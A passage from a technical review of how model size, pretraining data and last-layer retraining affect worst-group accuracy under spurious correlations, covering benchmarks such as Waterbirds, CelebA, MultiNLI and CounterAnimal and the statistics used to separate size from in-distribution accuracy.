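In the same results, larger models mostly do not gain more worst-group accuracy than their in-distribution accuracy predicts. From the smallest ViT to the largest, worst-group accuracy rises by 17.7 points and the deviation hardly changes. From the narrow BiT-M-R50x1 to the version three times as wide, worst-group accuracy rises by 5.4 points and the deviation falls by 1.6. Only the step from ViT-S/16 to ViT-B/16 brings a larger gain than predicted, by 2.5 points, and there the researchers fine-tuned the larger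 network for twice as many steps.

The averages in this table are probably not in-distribution accuracies. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 had an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, while BiT-M-R50x1 has a much higher worst-group accuracy but an average of only 92.1%. Raw test accuracy, with half of the birds on the wrong background, would explain the lower average. If the paper used it, the fit compares two accuracies under shift, and the ConvNeXt does not belong on the same plot because its average is weighted by the training set's group proportions.

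The consistency figures bear more directly on reliance on the background. ViT-B/16 and the largest BiT differ by 8.8 points on the worst group but by only one point in consistency (93.9% against 92.9%). One would expect a wider gap in consistency if the transformer's advantage came from ignoring the background. The figures are probably somewhat too high for all the networks, because the 11,788 pairs used are exactly as many as the images in the Waterbirds training, validation and test sets combined, and so probably include birds the networks saw in training.

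The best evidence for an architecture effect comes from a variant of CelebA where the task is to recognise grey hair and most of the grey-haired people are men. ViT-B/16 and BiT-M-R50x3 have nearly the same average accuracy there (97.4% and 97.3%), but the ViT does 4.3 points better on the worst group, with standard deviations of about half a point over three runs. Average accuracy does not predict this gap, but the two models were trained with different recipes, so the gap may not be due to architecture.

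In those recipes for Waterbirds and CelebA, the ViTs had a learning rate ten times as high as the BiTs, and ViT-B/16 was fine-tuned for 2,000 steps and the BiTs for 500. With batches of 512 images, this comes to about 214 passes through the Waterbirds training set for the ViT and 53 for the BiTs. The difference could matter because, in the paper's longer run with ViT-S/16, average accuracy stopped rising after 30 passes, while accuracy on the minority examples took 50 passes to level off.

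Yang and colleagues got a different ranking in 2023 when they compared ResNets with ViT-B under standard training. With ImageNet-21k pretraining, the ResNet had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (74.5% against 69.9%). ViT-B was ahead on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in various contexts. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the result depended on the pretraining data and on how they selected the model. Their ViT-B score on Waterbirds is also 19 points below the 89.3% from the other paper, for the same architecture and nominally the same pretraining data. Differences in fine-tuning are the most likely explanation, and their effect looks larger than any plausible difference between transformers and convolutional networks.

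### Ten thousand models and the choice of metric

The architecture comparison is a small part of Yang and colleagues' study. They trained over 10,000 models, using 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method they tried 16 random settings and repeated the best one with three seeds. Worst-group accuracy rose with adjusted accuracy, as described earlier, but fell as worst-case precision rose. A class's precision is the share of inputs assigned to it that belong to it, and worst-case precision is the lowest precision of any class.

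This inverse relation shows how a network can appear to beat the line without getting any better at telling landbirds from waterbirds. Take the invented Waterbirds network from earlier, with accuracies of 99% on land and 80% on water for landbirds, and 60% and 95% for waterbirds. On the test set, it labels about 1,469 images "waterbird" and is right about 995 of them, a precision of 67.8%. Suppose that lowering the threshold for answering "waterbird" changes the accuracies to 97% and 68% for landbirds, and 80% and 98% for waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, with landbirds on water as the new worst group. Precision falls to 59.1%, because landbirds are far more common and the network now labels more of them "waterbird". In-distribution accuracy falls from 96.9% to 95.9%.

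On a plot of worst-group accuracy against in-distribution accuracy, the network has moved up and to the left, so it has a large surplus, but it has learned nothing new about birds. A larger network above the line should therefore also have precision no lower than the small network's. Otherwise its gain may come only from a different trade-off between the classes, which a developer could get by moving the small network's threshold.

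Worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision are not always inversely related. Yang and colleagues show the inverse relation in scatter plots on representative datasets, but in their average results on Waterbirds the two rise together. When group labels were available, standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 69.1% and a worst-case precision of 60.7%, while LISA, which trains on blends of pairs of images, had 88.7% and 79.5%. Methods that actually improve the classifier seem to raise both.

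We can't judge the effect of size from the 10,000 models because they differ mainly in training method, and the tables that do compare networks list worst-group accuracy without in-distribution accuracy. In one of those tables, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT with 40% fewer parameters and the same pretraining text, scored 51.8% on the worst group of CivilComments under standard training, while BERT scored 65.6%. When Yang and colleagues selected models using group labels, the gap fell from 13.8 points to 6.6, so about half of the apparent effect of size depended on how they selected models.

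### Newer backbones

There appears to be no published repeat of the 78-network comparison with backbones from 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is the DINOv2 result from Rammohan and colleagues, who trained only a linear classifier on frozen features and did not fit a line. A line fitted to the six networks in the table above can serve as a baseline, since both papers seem to report accuracy on the shifted test set. At the average accuracies of the smallest and largest DINOv2 backbones, this line predicts worst-group accuracies of 67.9% and 90.7%, while the actual figures are 72.7% and 92.8%. The smaller backbone is 4.8 points above the line and the larger is 2.1 points above it, so the gain from smaller to larger is 20.1 points, slightly less than the predicted 22.8. This check is rough because both backbones lie a little outside the range of the six networks, and fitting a linear classifier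 is not the same as fine-tuning.

The benefit of size also varies between benchmarks. Rammohan and colleagues tested the same two backbones on Spawrious, a set of artificial images of dogs against different backgrounds. On one version, the larger backbone raised worst-group accuracy by 6.0 points and test accuracy by 7.3. On a harder version, it raised worst-group accuracy by 27.4 points and test accuracy by 13.1, so a baseline from one version would be badly wrong on the other.

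*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* includes a still newer family, SigLIP 2, which learns from images and captions. From the smallest of three sizes to the largest, average accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 95.7% to 98.2% and worst-group accuracy from 92.4% to 95.6%. These accuracies were measured after applying a method that removes reliance on the background, so they don't show how the networks perform under standard training. Worst-group accuracies this high also leave little room on Waterbirds for a larger network to gain more than its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

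## The line after retraining only the last layer

A network can misclassify a gull in a forest because its backbone represents the beak and feet poorly, or because its last layer gives the forest more weight than the bird. Worst-group accuracy under standard training does not distinguish between these failures. The advantage of larger networks could therefore come from better features in the backbone, or mainly from the last layer, which can be retrained on a few hundred labelled images.

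Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, separated the two failures by removing the background. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tested it on the usual images and on the same birds against plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A network trained without minority examples scored 38.4% and 94% respectively. A third, trained on evenly mixed backgrounds, scored 94.7% on grey, so all three networks had learned to recognise the birds about equally well.

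They also found that the network's score for a class on a full image is close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. This resembles the toy model with a core signal and a spurious signal. The last layer adds up the features, so refitting it can shrink the background's contribution without changing the backbone.

### How last-layer retraining works

The method, also called deep feature reweighting, needs a held-out set with group labels. For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, the steps are:

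1. Train the whole network with standard training, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, pass every held-out image through the backbone and save its features, which are 2,048 numbers per image. Rescale each feature to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the held-out data.
3. Build a balanced subset by keeping every image of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each other group. For the Waterbirds validation set this gives 4 × 133, or 532, images.
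4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of the subset, with a penalty on the size of the weights.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random subsets, and average the ten sets of weights to get the new last layer.

With features $z_i$ and labels $y_i = \pm 1$, the fourth step solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \|w\|_1 + C \sum_i \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot z_i + b)}\right)$$

The penalty $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it pushes many of them to exactly zero. This matters because there are about four times as many features as images. Kirichenko and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 87.7% without the penalty and 92.9% with it. To choose $C$, they fit the classifier on half of the validation set, measure worst-group accuracy on the other half, and refit on the whole set.

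| Benchmark | Worst group before | Worst group after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (16 overlapping groups) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Mean accuracy here uses the training mix of groups, and it falls because the spurious feature is a useful cue for most examples in that mix.

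The data used to refit the last layer should be new to the backbone. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted it on a balanced subset of the training images, worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 80.7%, compared with 88.3% on held-out data. The backbone had already fitted the training images, so their features differed from those of new images in the same groups.

### Training settings mostly change the last layer

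Kirichenko and colleagues trained the Waterbirds network with eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and image augmentation. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before last-layer retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it.

Izmailov and colleagues found the same for several other training choices. On CelebA with upsampled classes, the 31-point benefit of stopping early shrank to about one point after retraining (89.6% against 88.3%). Training without weight decay gave the worst CelebA result before retraining and the best one after it. Group DRO, which uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group, beat standard training on Waterbirds by 90.7% to 68.9%, but after retraining, standard training was slightly ahead, 91.1% to 89.9%.

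Retraining the last layer also reduced the standard deviation across three standard training runs with different seeds, from 2.0 to 0.8 points on Waterbirds, from 2.1 to 0.9 on CelebA and from 1.1 to 0.3 on MultiNLI. Some of the scatter around the line under standard training therefore comes from noise in how the last layer weights the features.

### The lines across architectures

Izmailov and colleagues retrained the last layer of every network in their image comparison and plotted the new worst-group accuracy against the original network's mean accuracy. The conference version of their paper gives these slopes and $r^2$ values:

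| Benchmark | Slope before | $r^2$ before | Slope after | $r^2$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 8.3 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 1.0 |
| CelebA | 3.9 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| FMoW | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| CXR-14 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

On Waterbirds and CelebA the flat stretches disappear, and the networks with the best mean accuracy also have the best retrained worst-group accuracy. An $r^2$ that rounds to 1.0 is at least 0.95, so if the retrained Waterbirds scores were spread evenly between 60% and 97%, their deviations from the line would have a standard deviation of at most 2.4 points, compared with about 6 before retraining.

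On FMoW the relation is still strong, but retraining did not strengthen it, probably because the dataset has no misleading shortcut and so there is less to correct in the last layer.

CXR-14 is different because it has no healthy patients with a chest drain, so one of the four groups is empty and a balanced set can't be built. The aim is also not to make the classifier ignore the drain. Izmailov and colleagues therefore refitted the last layer on all the validation data without balancing. This often brought little improvement, which suggests to them that the original networks already weighted the features correctly. The low $r^2$ is weak evidence about feature quality, because the refitting did not remove reliance on the drain.

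The best retrained networks reached 97.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, both with a ConvNeXt-Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k and then ImageNet-1k. The best FMoW result was 50.6%, from a ConvNeXt-Small, because larger versions needed too much compute. The FMoW score partly reflects newer data, since the validation images come from the same years as the test images and the training images are older.

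If much of the scatter under standard training comes from the last layer, and feature quality follows accuracy, then a larger network's features are better by about as much as its mean accuracy suggests. But Izmailov and colleagues did not break down the retrained results by size, so the scatter could hide a gain of a point or two in larger networks' worst-group accuracy beyond what their mean accuracy suggests.

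### What the retrained score measures

After its last layer is retrained, a ResNet-50 has a mean accuracy of 94.2% on Waterbirds and a worst-group accuracy of 92.9%, so the worst group is now almost as easy as the rest. Worst-group accuracy is then close to a plain measure of how well the model tells birds apart, which makes it less surprising that it follows ordinary accuracy.

The two axes also measure different classifiers, because the horizontal axis shows the accuracy of the original network, including the last layer that retraining discards. One of the eight Waterbirds settings shows how this can matter. With ten times the usual weight decay, the ResNet-50's mean accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.4%, but its retrained worst-group accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 88.0%. A slope of 3.9 would predict a fall of 14 points rather than five. The line therefore fits results across architectures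 better than results across training settings for one architecture.

A developer without group labels cannot obtain the retrained scores. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why earlier work had seen gains even when the held-out data were as imbalanced as the training data. They found that retraining gave no improvement over standard training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, and large improvements when its balance was better. Their measurements did not support their initial hypothesis that training squeezes the features of each class together on the training images but not on new ones, so that refitting on new images finds a better boundary. Two variants that do not use group labels for the refit worked mainly because they balanced the groups indirectly.

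The retrained line therefore shows the worst-group accuracy that a model's features allow when its last layer is retrained on balanced data. It does not predict the worst-group accuracy of a network deployed after standard training. For the question about size, the line is most useful for diagnosing a surplus found under standard training. If the surplus disappears after retraining, it came from the last layer.

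### Pretraining overlap on Waterbirds

A network can get a high retrained score without learning features from the benchmark. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, skipped the Waterbirds training set, and fitted only a last layer to the balanced validation images. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% when they fine-tuned the backbone first. A ConvNeXt-Large pretrained on ImageNet-22k reached 94% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it.

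The ImageNet-22k classes include many of the Waterbirds species, so this network had already learned from labelled photographs to tell them apart. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds should not be a primary measure of feature learning, especially with large-scale pretraining. The same overlap could produce a line when retrained worst-group accuracy is plotted against mean accuracy on Waterbirds, because a network that learned more about birds in pretraining will score higher on both, whatever its size.

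Pretraining labels do seem to help more on Waterbirds than elsewhere. With a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on each benchmark and then retrained, Izmailov and colleagues compared starting points:

| Starting point | Waterbirds | CelebA | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 56% | 86% | 28% |
| ImageNet-1k with labels | 94% | 88% | 44% |
| ImageNet-1k without labels (three methods) | 85–89% | 87–89% | 40–45% |

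Labels add five to nine points on Waterbirds and make almost no difference on the other two benchmarks. Pretraining of any kind makes little difference for this network on CelebA, probably because the training set is large enough for the network to learn hair colour from scratch.

Pretraining data can also overlap with a benchmark when the model learns without labels. *DINOv2* (2023), which introduced the backbones of that name, lists the datasets used to assemble their 142 million pretraining images. One is the training split of CUB-200-2011, the collection from which Waterbirds takes its birds. The developers used its 5,994 photographs to retrieve similar images from a larger pool and kept a million of them. The DINOv2 backbones were therefore pretrained on many pictures of birds like those in Waterbirds.

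Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because the line is just as tight on CelebA, where fine-tuning makes a larger difference. Kirichenko and colleagues report that, after last-layer retraining, an ImageNet ResNet-50 reached a worst-group accuracy of 73.1% without fine-tuning on CelebA and 88.3% with it. The gap is smaller in the Izmailov comparison, where the strongest backbone, a ConvNeXt-XLarge, reached 88.3% without fine-tuning on CelebA and the best fine-tuned network reached 92.2%.

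#### MultiNLI as a contrast

Text networks can't rely on their pretraining in this way. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a balanced last layer to the four MultiNLI networks, first on the pretrained backbone and then on the backbone after training on MultiNLI. The last column is the deviation from a probit line fitted to the four trained networks, with the original in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis.

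| Network | Pretrained backbone | After training on MultiNLI | Deviation from line |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 37.4% | 73.8% | +0.2 |
| BERT-Large | 34.4% | 76.6% | −0.1 |
| DeBERTa-Base | 58.5% | 82.3% | −0.4 |
| DeBERTa-Large | 61.8% | 84.8% | +0.3 |

Chance accuracy is 33% with three labels, so the pretrained BERTs have almost no usable features for the worst group. BERT-Large starts behind BERT-Base and overtakes it only by learning from MultiNLI. A line on MultiNLI is therefore better evidence about learning the core feature than a line on Waterbirds.

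The fitted line has a slope of 1.05 and an $R^2$ of 0.996, and the deviations are smaller than under standard training. From BERT-Base to BERT-Large, the retrained score rises by 2.8 points, against a predicted 3.1. From DeBERTa-Base to DeBERTa-Large, it rises by 2.5, against a predicted 1.9. Under standard training, DeBERTa-Large gained 1.9 points less than predicted. That shortfall disappears after retraining, so the last layer, or seed noise in it, seems to have caused it. Four networks are still too few to settle whether larger models gain more than predicted, and the line was fitted to the same networks it is used to test.

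Izmailov and colleagues also refitted the last layer to detect negation words, the spurious feature, instead of the label. Worst-group accuracy on that task was 80.2% for DeBERTa-Base and 68.3% for DeBERTa-Large, so information about negation is less readily available in the larger network's features. The gap existed before training on MultiNLI (77.0% against 66.4%), which suggests it comes from pretraining. This hints that a larger backbone can be less useful for the shortcut, but a network can have a feature available without relying on it, and the comparison involves only one pair of models.

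### Does retraining recover the core feature equally well at every size?

Rammohan and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence. They froze four sizes of DINOv2 and compared an ordinary linear classifier, fitted to the full training set, with a balanced refit. The figures below are worst-group accuracies, first on Waterbirds and then on MetaShift Cat vs. Dog, which has only indoor cats and outdoor dogs in its training set and reverses the pairing at test time.

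| Backbone | Parameters | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, balanced | Cat vs. Dog, ordinary | Cat vs. Dog, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21M | 72.7% | 90.4% | 56.0% | 54.5% |
| ViT-B | 86M | 84.0% | 94.0% | 68.2% | 65.9% |
| ViT-L | 300M | 89.3% | 97.1% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| ViT-G | 1.1B | 92.8% | 96.4% | 76.8% | 74.2% |

On Waterbirds, balancing adds 17.7 points of worst-group accuracy for the smallest backbone and 3.6 for the largest. This shrinks the gain from size from 20.1 points to 6.0, so about 14 of the 20 points came from how the ordinary classifier weighed the features. With the larger backbones, ordinary fitting already produces a last layer close to the best one, which looks like reduced reliance on the background. The gain from size is still no more than in-distribution accuracy predicts, because the rough baseline from the six ImageNet-21k networks had predicted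 a slightly larger one.

The remaining six points suggest that larger backbones represent the birds better, but that the improvement levels off. ViT-L and ViT-G are about level after balancing, although ViT-G is 0.9 points ahead in ordinary test accuracy. Some of the original Waterbirds labels are wrong, which may limit any network at this level. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* reports a similar plateau using a different method to remove the background's influence. For CLIP, worst-group accuracy rose by 3.1 points from the Base to the Large backbone and by 0.3 from Large to Huge. For SigLIP 2, the two gains were 2.9 and 0.3 points.

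Backbone size matters more when the core feature is harder to extract. On the two hard versions of Spawrious, a dataset of artificial dog images, accuracy after the balanced refit rose from 74.9% with ViT-S to 89.9% with ViT-G on one and from 49.9% to 73.9% on the other. Most of each gain came between ViT-S and ViT-B. So retraining recovers the core feature less well with the smallest backbones.

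The method fails in the Cat vs. Dog columns for lack of suitable data. Rammohan and colleagues had no separate validation set for this benchmark and refitted the last layer on part of the training set, which has no outdoor cats or indoor dogs. Balancing that data could not break the correlation between animal and setting, and the refitted model did worse than the ordinary classifier at every size.

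## Separating size from pretraining data and training recipe

A larger model usually differs from a smaller one in more than parameter count. Developers often give their biggest models more pretraining data, a newer recipe and higher-resolution images, and any of these can raise worst-group accuracy. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) includes results for two versions of a CLIP model that use the same huge vision transformer and differ most obviously in image resolution. On photographs of animals against unusual backgrounds, the version for images 224 pixels wide scored 79.1%, and the version for 384 pixels scored 83.7%.

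### Comparing sizes within one family

The cleanest comparison uses networks from one family with the same pretraining data, resolution and recipe. The recipe has to suit every size, since untuned settings hurt the performance of some of the vision transformers in the 78-network comparison. Patch size matters too, because ViT-B/16 has almost the same number of parameters as ViT-B/32 but cuts the image into four times as many patches.

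Some experiments control the data completely. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) uses a synthetic training set in which certain family names correlate with particular personal attributes. Language models trained on it answer questions less accurately as the correlation gets stronger, and this holds across model sizes.

When the models in a series differ only in size, their in-distribution accuracy changes only because size does, so the series alone can't show whether a worst-group gain follows size or in-distribution accuracy. It still needs a separate baseline of equal-sized models that differ in in-distribution accuracy. Any changes to training length in that baseline should be small, since very short training moved a ResNet-50 far below the Waterbirds line.

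### Regression with size as a variable

With many models from several families, a regression can estimate the effect of size directly. For model $i$ from family $f$ with $P_i$ parameters,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{WGA}_i) = \alpha_f + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{ID}_i) + \gamma \log_2 P_i + \varepsilon_i$$

- $\beta$ is the slope of the line, meaning the change in probit worst-group accuracy per unit of probit in-distribution accuracy among models of equal size in one family.
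- $\gamma$ is the change in probit worst-group accuracy for each doubling of parameters at fixed in-distribution accuracy. A positive $\gamma$ means that larger models gain more than their accuracy predicts.
- $\alpha_f$ is the family's offset. It absorbs whatever all members of a family share, such as architecture and pretraining data.
- $\varepsilon_i$ is what remains, including noise from seeds and test examples.

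If the probit-scale coefficient $\gamma$ is 0.05, a model with ten times the parameters and the same in-distribution accuracy would have a worst-group accuracy of 75.5% instead of 70%.

The estimate of $\gamma$ is imprecise when accuracy and size rise together. Its variance is proportional to $1/(1-R^2_P)$, where $R^2_P$ is the share of the variation in log size that family and accuracy can predict. When that share is 90%, the variance is ten times what it would be with no overlap. Noise in in-distribution accuracy also biases the estimate. It shrinks $\beta$, and because larger models tend to be more accurate, part of the effect of accuracy is attributed to size. A small positive $\gamma$ can therefore be an artefact of this noise.

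If larger models in a family were also pretrained on more data, the family offset does not separate the effect of size from the effect of data. The analyst then has to add a term for the amount of data or drop the models trained on a different amount from the rest of the family.

A partial correlation answers the same question in one number. Let $S$ be log size, $W$ probit worst-group accuracy and $A$ probit in-distribution accuracy, with $r$ for the ordinary correlation between two of them:

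$$r_{SW\cdot A} = \frac{r_{SW} - r_{SA}\,r_{WA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SA}^2)(1-r_{WA}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation between size and worst-group accuracy is their correlation after subtracting from each what a linear fit on in-distribution accuracy predicts. Suppose size correlates 0.8 with in-distribution accuracy, which correlates 0.95 with worst-group accuracy. If size and worst-group accuracy correlate 0.76, the partial correlation is zero, and if they correlate 0.85, it is 0.48. Because a partial correlation has no units, 0.48 may amount to a fraction of a point of accuracy when the points lie very close to the line, so $\gamma$ is the better figure to report.

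### A worked case: CNS-Bench

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used a partial correlation on DeiT3, a family of vision transformers in five sizes, all trained on ImageNet-1k. They used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes and gradually altered them in 14 ways, with eight changes of style, such as cartoon or tattoo, and six of weather, such as snow or fog. These changes are visual nuisances rather than spurious correlations, so the study is more useful for its method than for what it implies about minority groups.

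Larger models lost less accuracy. Relative corruption error, which is a model's loss of accuracy under the shifts divided by that of the old network AlexNet, fell from 0.747 for the smallest DeiT3 to 0.582 for the largest. The partial correlation between size and shifted accuracy, controlling for in-distribution accuracy, was −0.358. Taken literally, this means larger models did slightly worse than their in-distribution accuracy predicted. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that larger models lost less accuracy because of their better in-distribution accuracy, not their extra parameters.

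This coefficient is hard to reconcile with the accuracies in the same paper. On unshifted images, all five models score 91% or 92%, with no trend. At the strongest shift, accuracy rises steadily with size, from 77% to 81%, and the reported unshifted accuracies cannot explain that rise. A partial correlation computed from these rounded figures, with the models ranked by size, is above +0.9. These figures do not refute the published value, because rounding to whole points hides most of the differences in unshifted accuracy.

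The published partial correlation of −0.358 also cannot come from only five data points. With five models and one control variable, a partial correlation must exceed 0.95 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. A value of −0.358 needs at least 32 points to be significant, so the calculation presumably pools many shifts and severities. Those points come from the same five networks and are not independent, so the result is weak evidence that size adds nothing, even for these shifts.

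### Models trained on different data

Using a line to predict a model's accuracy under shift assumes that the horizontal axis measures accuracy on the kind of data the model was trained on. If two models were trained on different datasets, a single test set can match the training data of only one. The other model scores lower on that test set than it would on its own kind of data, so the line underpredicts its accuracy under shift and the model appears unusually robust. This is why the lines for ImageNet models and for models trained on captioned photographs swapped places when Shi and colleagues changed the in-distribution test set.

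Their remedy is to use one in-distribution test set for each training collection and fit a plane instead of a line:

$$\beta(x,y) = \text{expit}\big(w_x\,\text{logit}(x) + w_y\,\text{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

$x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on the two test sets, and expit is the inverse of the logit. Effective robustness is the model's accuracy under distribution shift minus $\beta(x,y)$. The caption collections had no class labels, so the researchers made test sets from them by matching captions to ImageNet class names. They also trained models on mixtures of two collections in different proportions, so the fit would cover many combinations of the two accuracies.

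The table shows average effective robustness, in points, over four shifted versions of ImageNet. YFCC and LAION are collections of captioned images from the web.

| Models | ImageNet as the only test set | Two test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC | +2.6 | +0.8 |
| 14 CLIP models trained on LAION | +6.0 | 0.0 |
| Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION | +22.6 | +1.3 |

The apparent advantage of CLIP models mostly disappears. In the first two rows, this is partly because those models were used to fit the plane. The downloaded models were not, so the third row is the most persuasive. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, however, the downloaded models were still 7.5 points above the plane.

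In a comparison of model sizes, accuracy on the extra test set is a second accuracy term in the regression. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowing what each model was trained on, so it does not work for models with private training data.

Fine-tuning every model on the same benchmark reduces the problem, because the models then share a training distribution for the task. *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) found that CLIP models fine-tuned on the wildlife photographs of iWildCam followed the same line as models pretrained on ImageNet. Even retraining a single layer can change effective robustness, which *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) calculated for 89 models by comparing images with strong and weak spurious cues. CLIP's effective robustness dropped significantly after the researchers fitted a linear classifier to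 ImageNet on top of its unchanged image encoder.

### CounterAnimal: size, data quantity and data quality

Wang and colleagues built CounterAnimal to find the spurious features that CLIP models learn from web data. They collected photographs of ImageNet animals from the nature site iNaturalist, removed poor ones and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They tested a small CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION images, by having it match each photograph to one of 1,000 class names. They kept the animals for which its accuracy varied by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. For each animal, the background with the highest accuracy became the easy group and the one with the lowest became the hard group. The final dataset has 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The small model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

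They report separate findings on three factors:

- **Backbone size.** Among models trained on the two billion images of LAION-2B, the drop from easy to hard shrank from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG/14, the largest.
- **Data quantity.** Going from 400 million to two billion LAION images raised hard accuracy by only 1.0 point for ViT-B/16 and 3.0 for ViT-L/14.
- **Data quality.** With ViT-L/14, the drop was 16.0 points for LAION-2B and 9.4 for DataComp-1B, a more carefully filtered collection half the size.

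A constant probit gap narrows in percentage points as accuracy rises, so a shrinking drop does not by itself show a surplus. Testing for a surplus requires models of the same size with different accuracies, which the published results include. Four ViT-B/16 models, each trained on a different dataset, fall near a probit line with a slope of 1.00 and an offset of −0.49, with easy accuracy on the horizontal axis. This excludes the LAION-400M model, as the paper does when comparing sizes, because the model used to choose the photographs was trained on that dataset. The line gives a prediction for the larger ViT-L/14 trained on the same dataset.

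| Training data | Hard accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Hard accuracy, ViT-L/14 | Raw gain | Predicted gain | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's private data | 56.6% | 70.3% | 13.7 | 16.3 | −2.6 |
| LAION-2B | 53.2% | 66.3% | 13.1 | 11.7 | +1.4 |
| DataComp-1B | 64.2% | 79.9% | 15.7 | 13.2 | +2.5 |
| DFN-2B (also filtered) | 70.6% | 80.6% | 9.9 | 9.1 | +0.9 |

The average gain is 13.1 points, of which easy accuracy predicts 12.6. The remaining half point is small next to the spread between rows. The unexplained gain is slightly larger over a wider range of sizes. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14 on LAION-2B, hard accuracy rises 23.8 points, which is 4.2 more than the line predicts, or 3.0 more if the baseline includes the LAION-400M model. With four or five models in the baseline, a surplus of that size is indistinguishable from chance. Wang and colleagues are more positive, and conclude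 in their appendix on effective robustness that larger backbones and better data help notably more than additional data does.

Data quality also seems to move models along the line. The DataComp and DFN versions of ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 deviate by at most 1.3 points from a line through the five LAION-2B sizes from ViT-B/16 up. Filtered data make CLIP much more accurate on hard photographs, but by about as much as its higher accuracy on easy ones predicts.

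The effect of more pretraining data depends on the data used. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) compared versions of the same architectures and found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k can make them less vulnerable to spurious features. But *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million image-text pairs, was more sensitive to the background on Waterbirds than a modified CLIP trained on 12 million. Without any training on Waterbirds, OpenAI's model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land.

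#### How the choice of photographs affects the result

The hard group consists of photographs from backgrounds where one small CLIP model did badly. This puts models that resemble it at a disadvantage, and a larger model resembles it less. This effect can be checked on CounterAnimal-I, which Wang and colleagues built by repeating the procedure with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet as the selecting model. From ViT-B/16 to ViT-bigG/14, both trained on LAION-2B, the drop shrank by 9.4 points on the original dataset and 4.2 points on CounterAnimal-I, so less than half of the apparent benefit of size remained when the selecting model changed.

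The ranking of CLIP and ImageNet models also reverses between CounterAnimal and CounterAnimal-I. On CounterAnimal, an ImageNet ViT-B/16 and the LAION-2B CLIP ViT-H/14 have similar easy accuracy (85.0% and 85.7%), but the ImageNet model is more accurate on the hard group (75.0% vs. 73.1%). On CounterAnimal-I, the CLIP model is ahead, 71.0% to 66.6%.

The background probably doesn't cause most of the drop either. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, traced each of CLIP's errors to the image regions responsible for it. The background accounted for 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% on hard ones. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) similarly found that isolating the animal from its surroundings hardly changed the drops of some large CLIP models, which were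 roughly 10 and 6 points.

Agarwal and colleagues then made their own benchmark, COVAR, by using an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 backgrounds each. It allows a comparison of three sizes trained on LAION-2B:

| Network | Accuracy on varied backgrounds | Share of errors due to background | Images misclassified because of background |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
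| ViT-H/14 | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |

The last column multiplies the error rate by the share of errors due to the background. Larger models are slightly more accurate, but they make as many background errors as smaller ones, which fits general improvement better than reduced reliance on the background. Patch size made a bigger difference. With DataComp training, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 had nearly equal accuracy (55.8% and 55.7%), but the background caused 23.6% of the errors for ViT-B/32 and 14.2% for ViT-B/16. Someone comparing models with different patch sizes could easily attribute this difference to the number of parameters.

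### Models without task training

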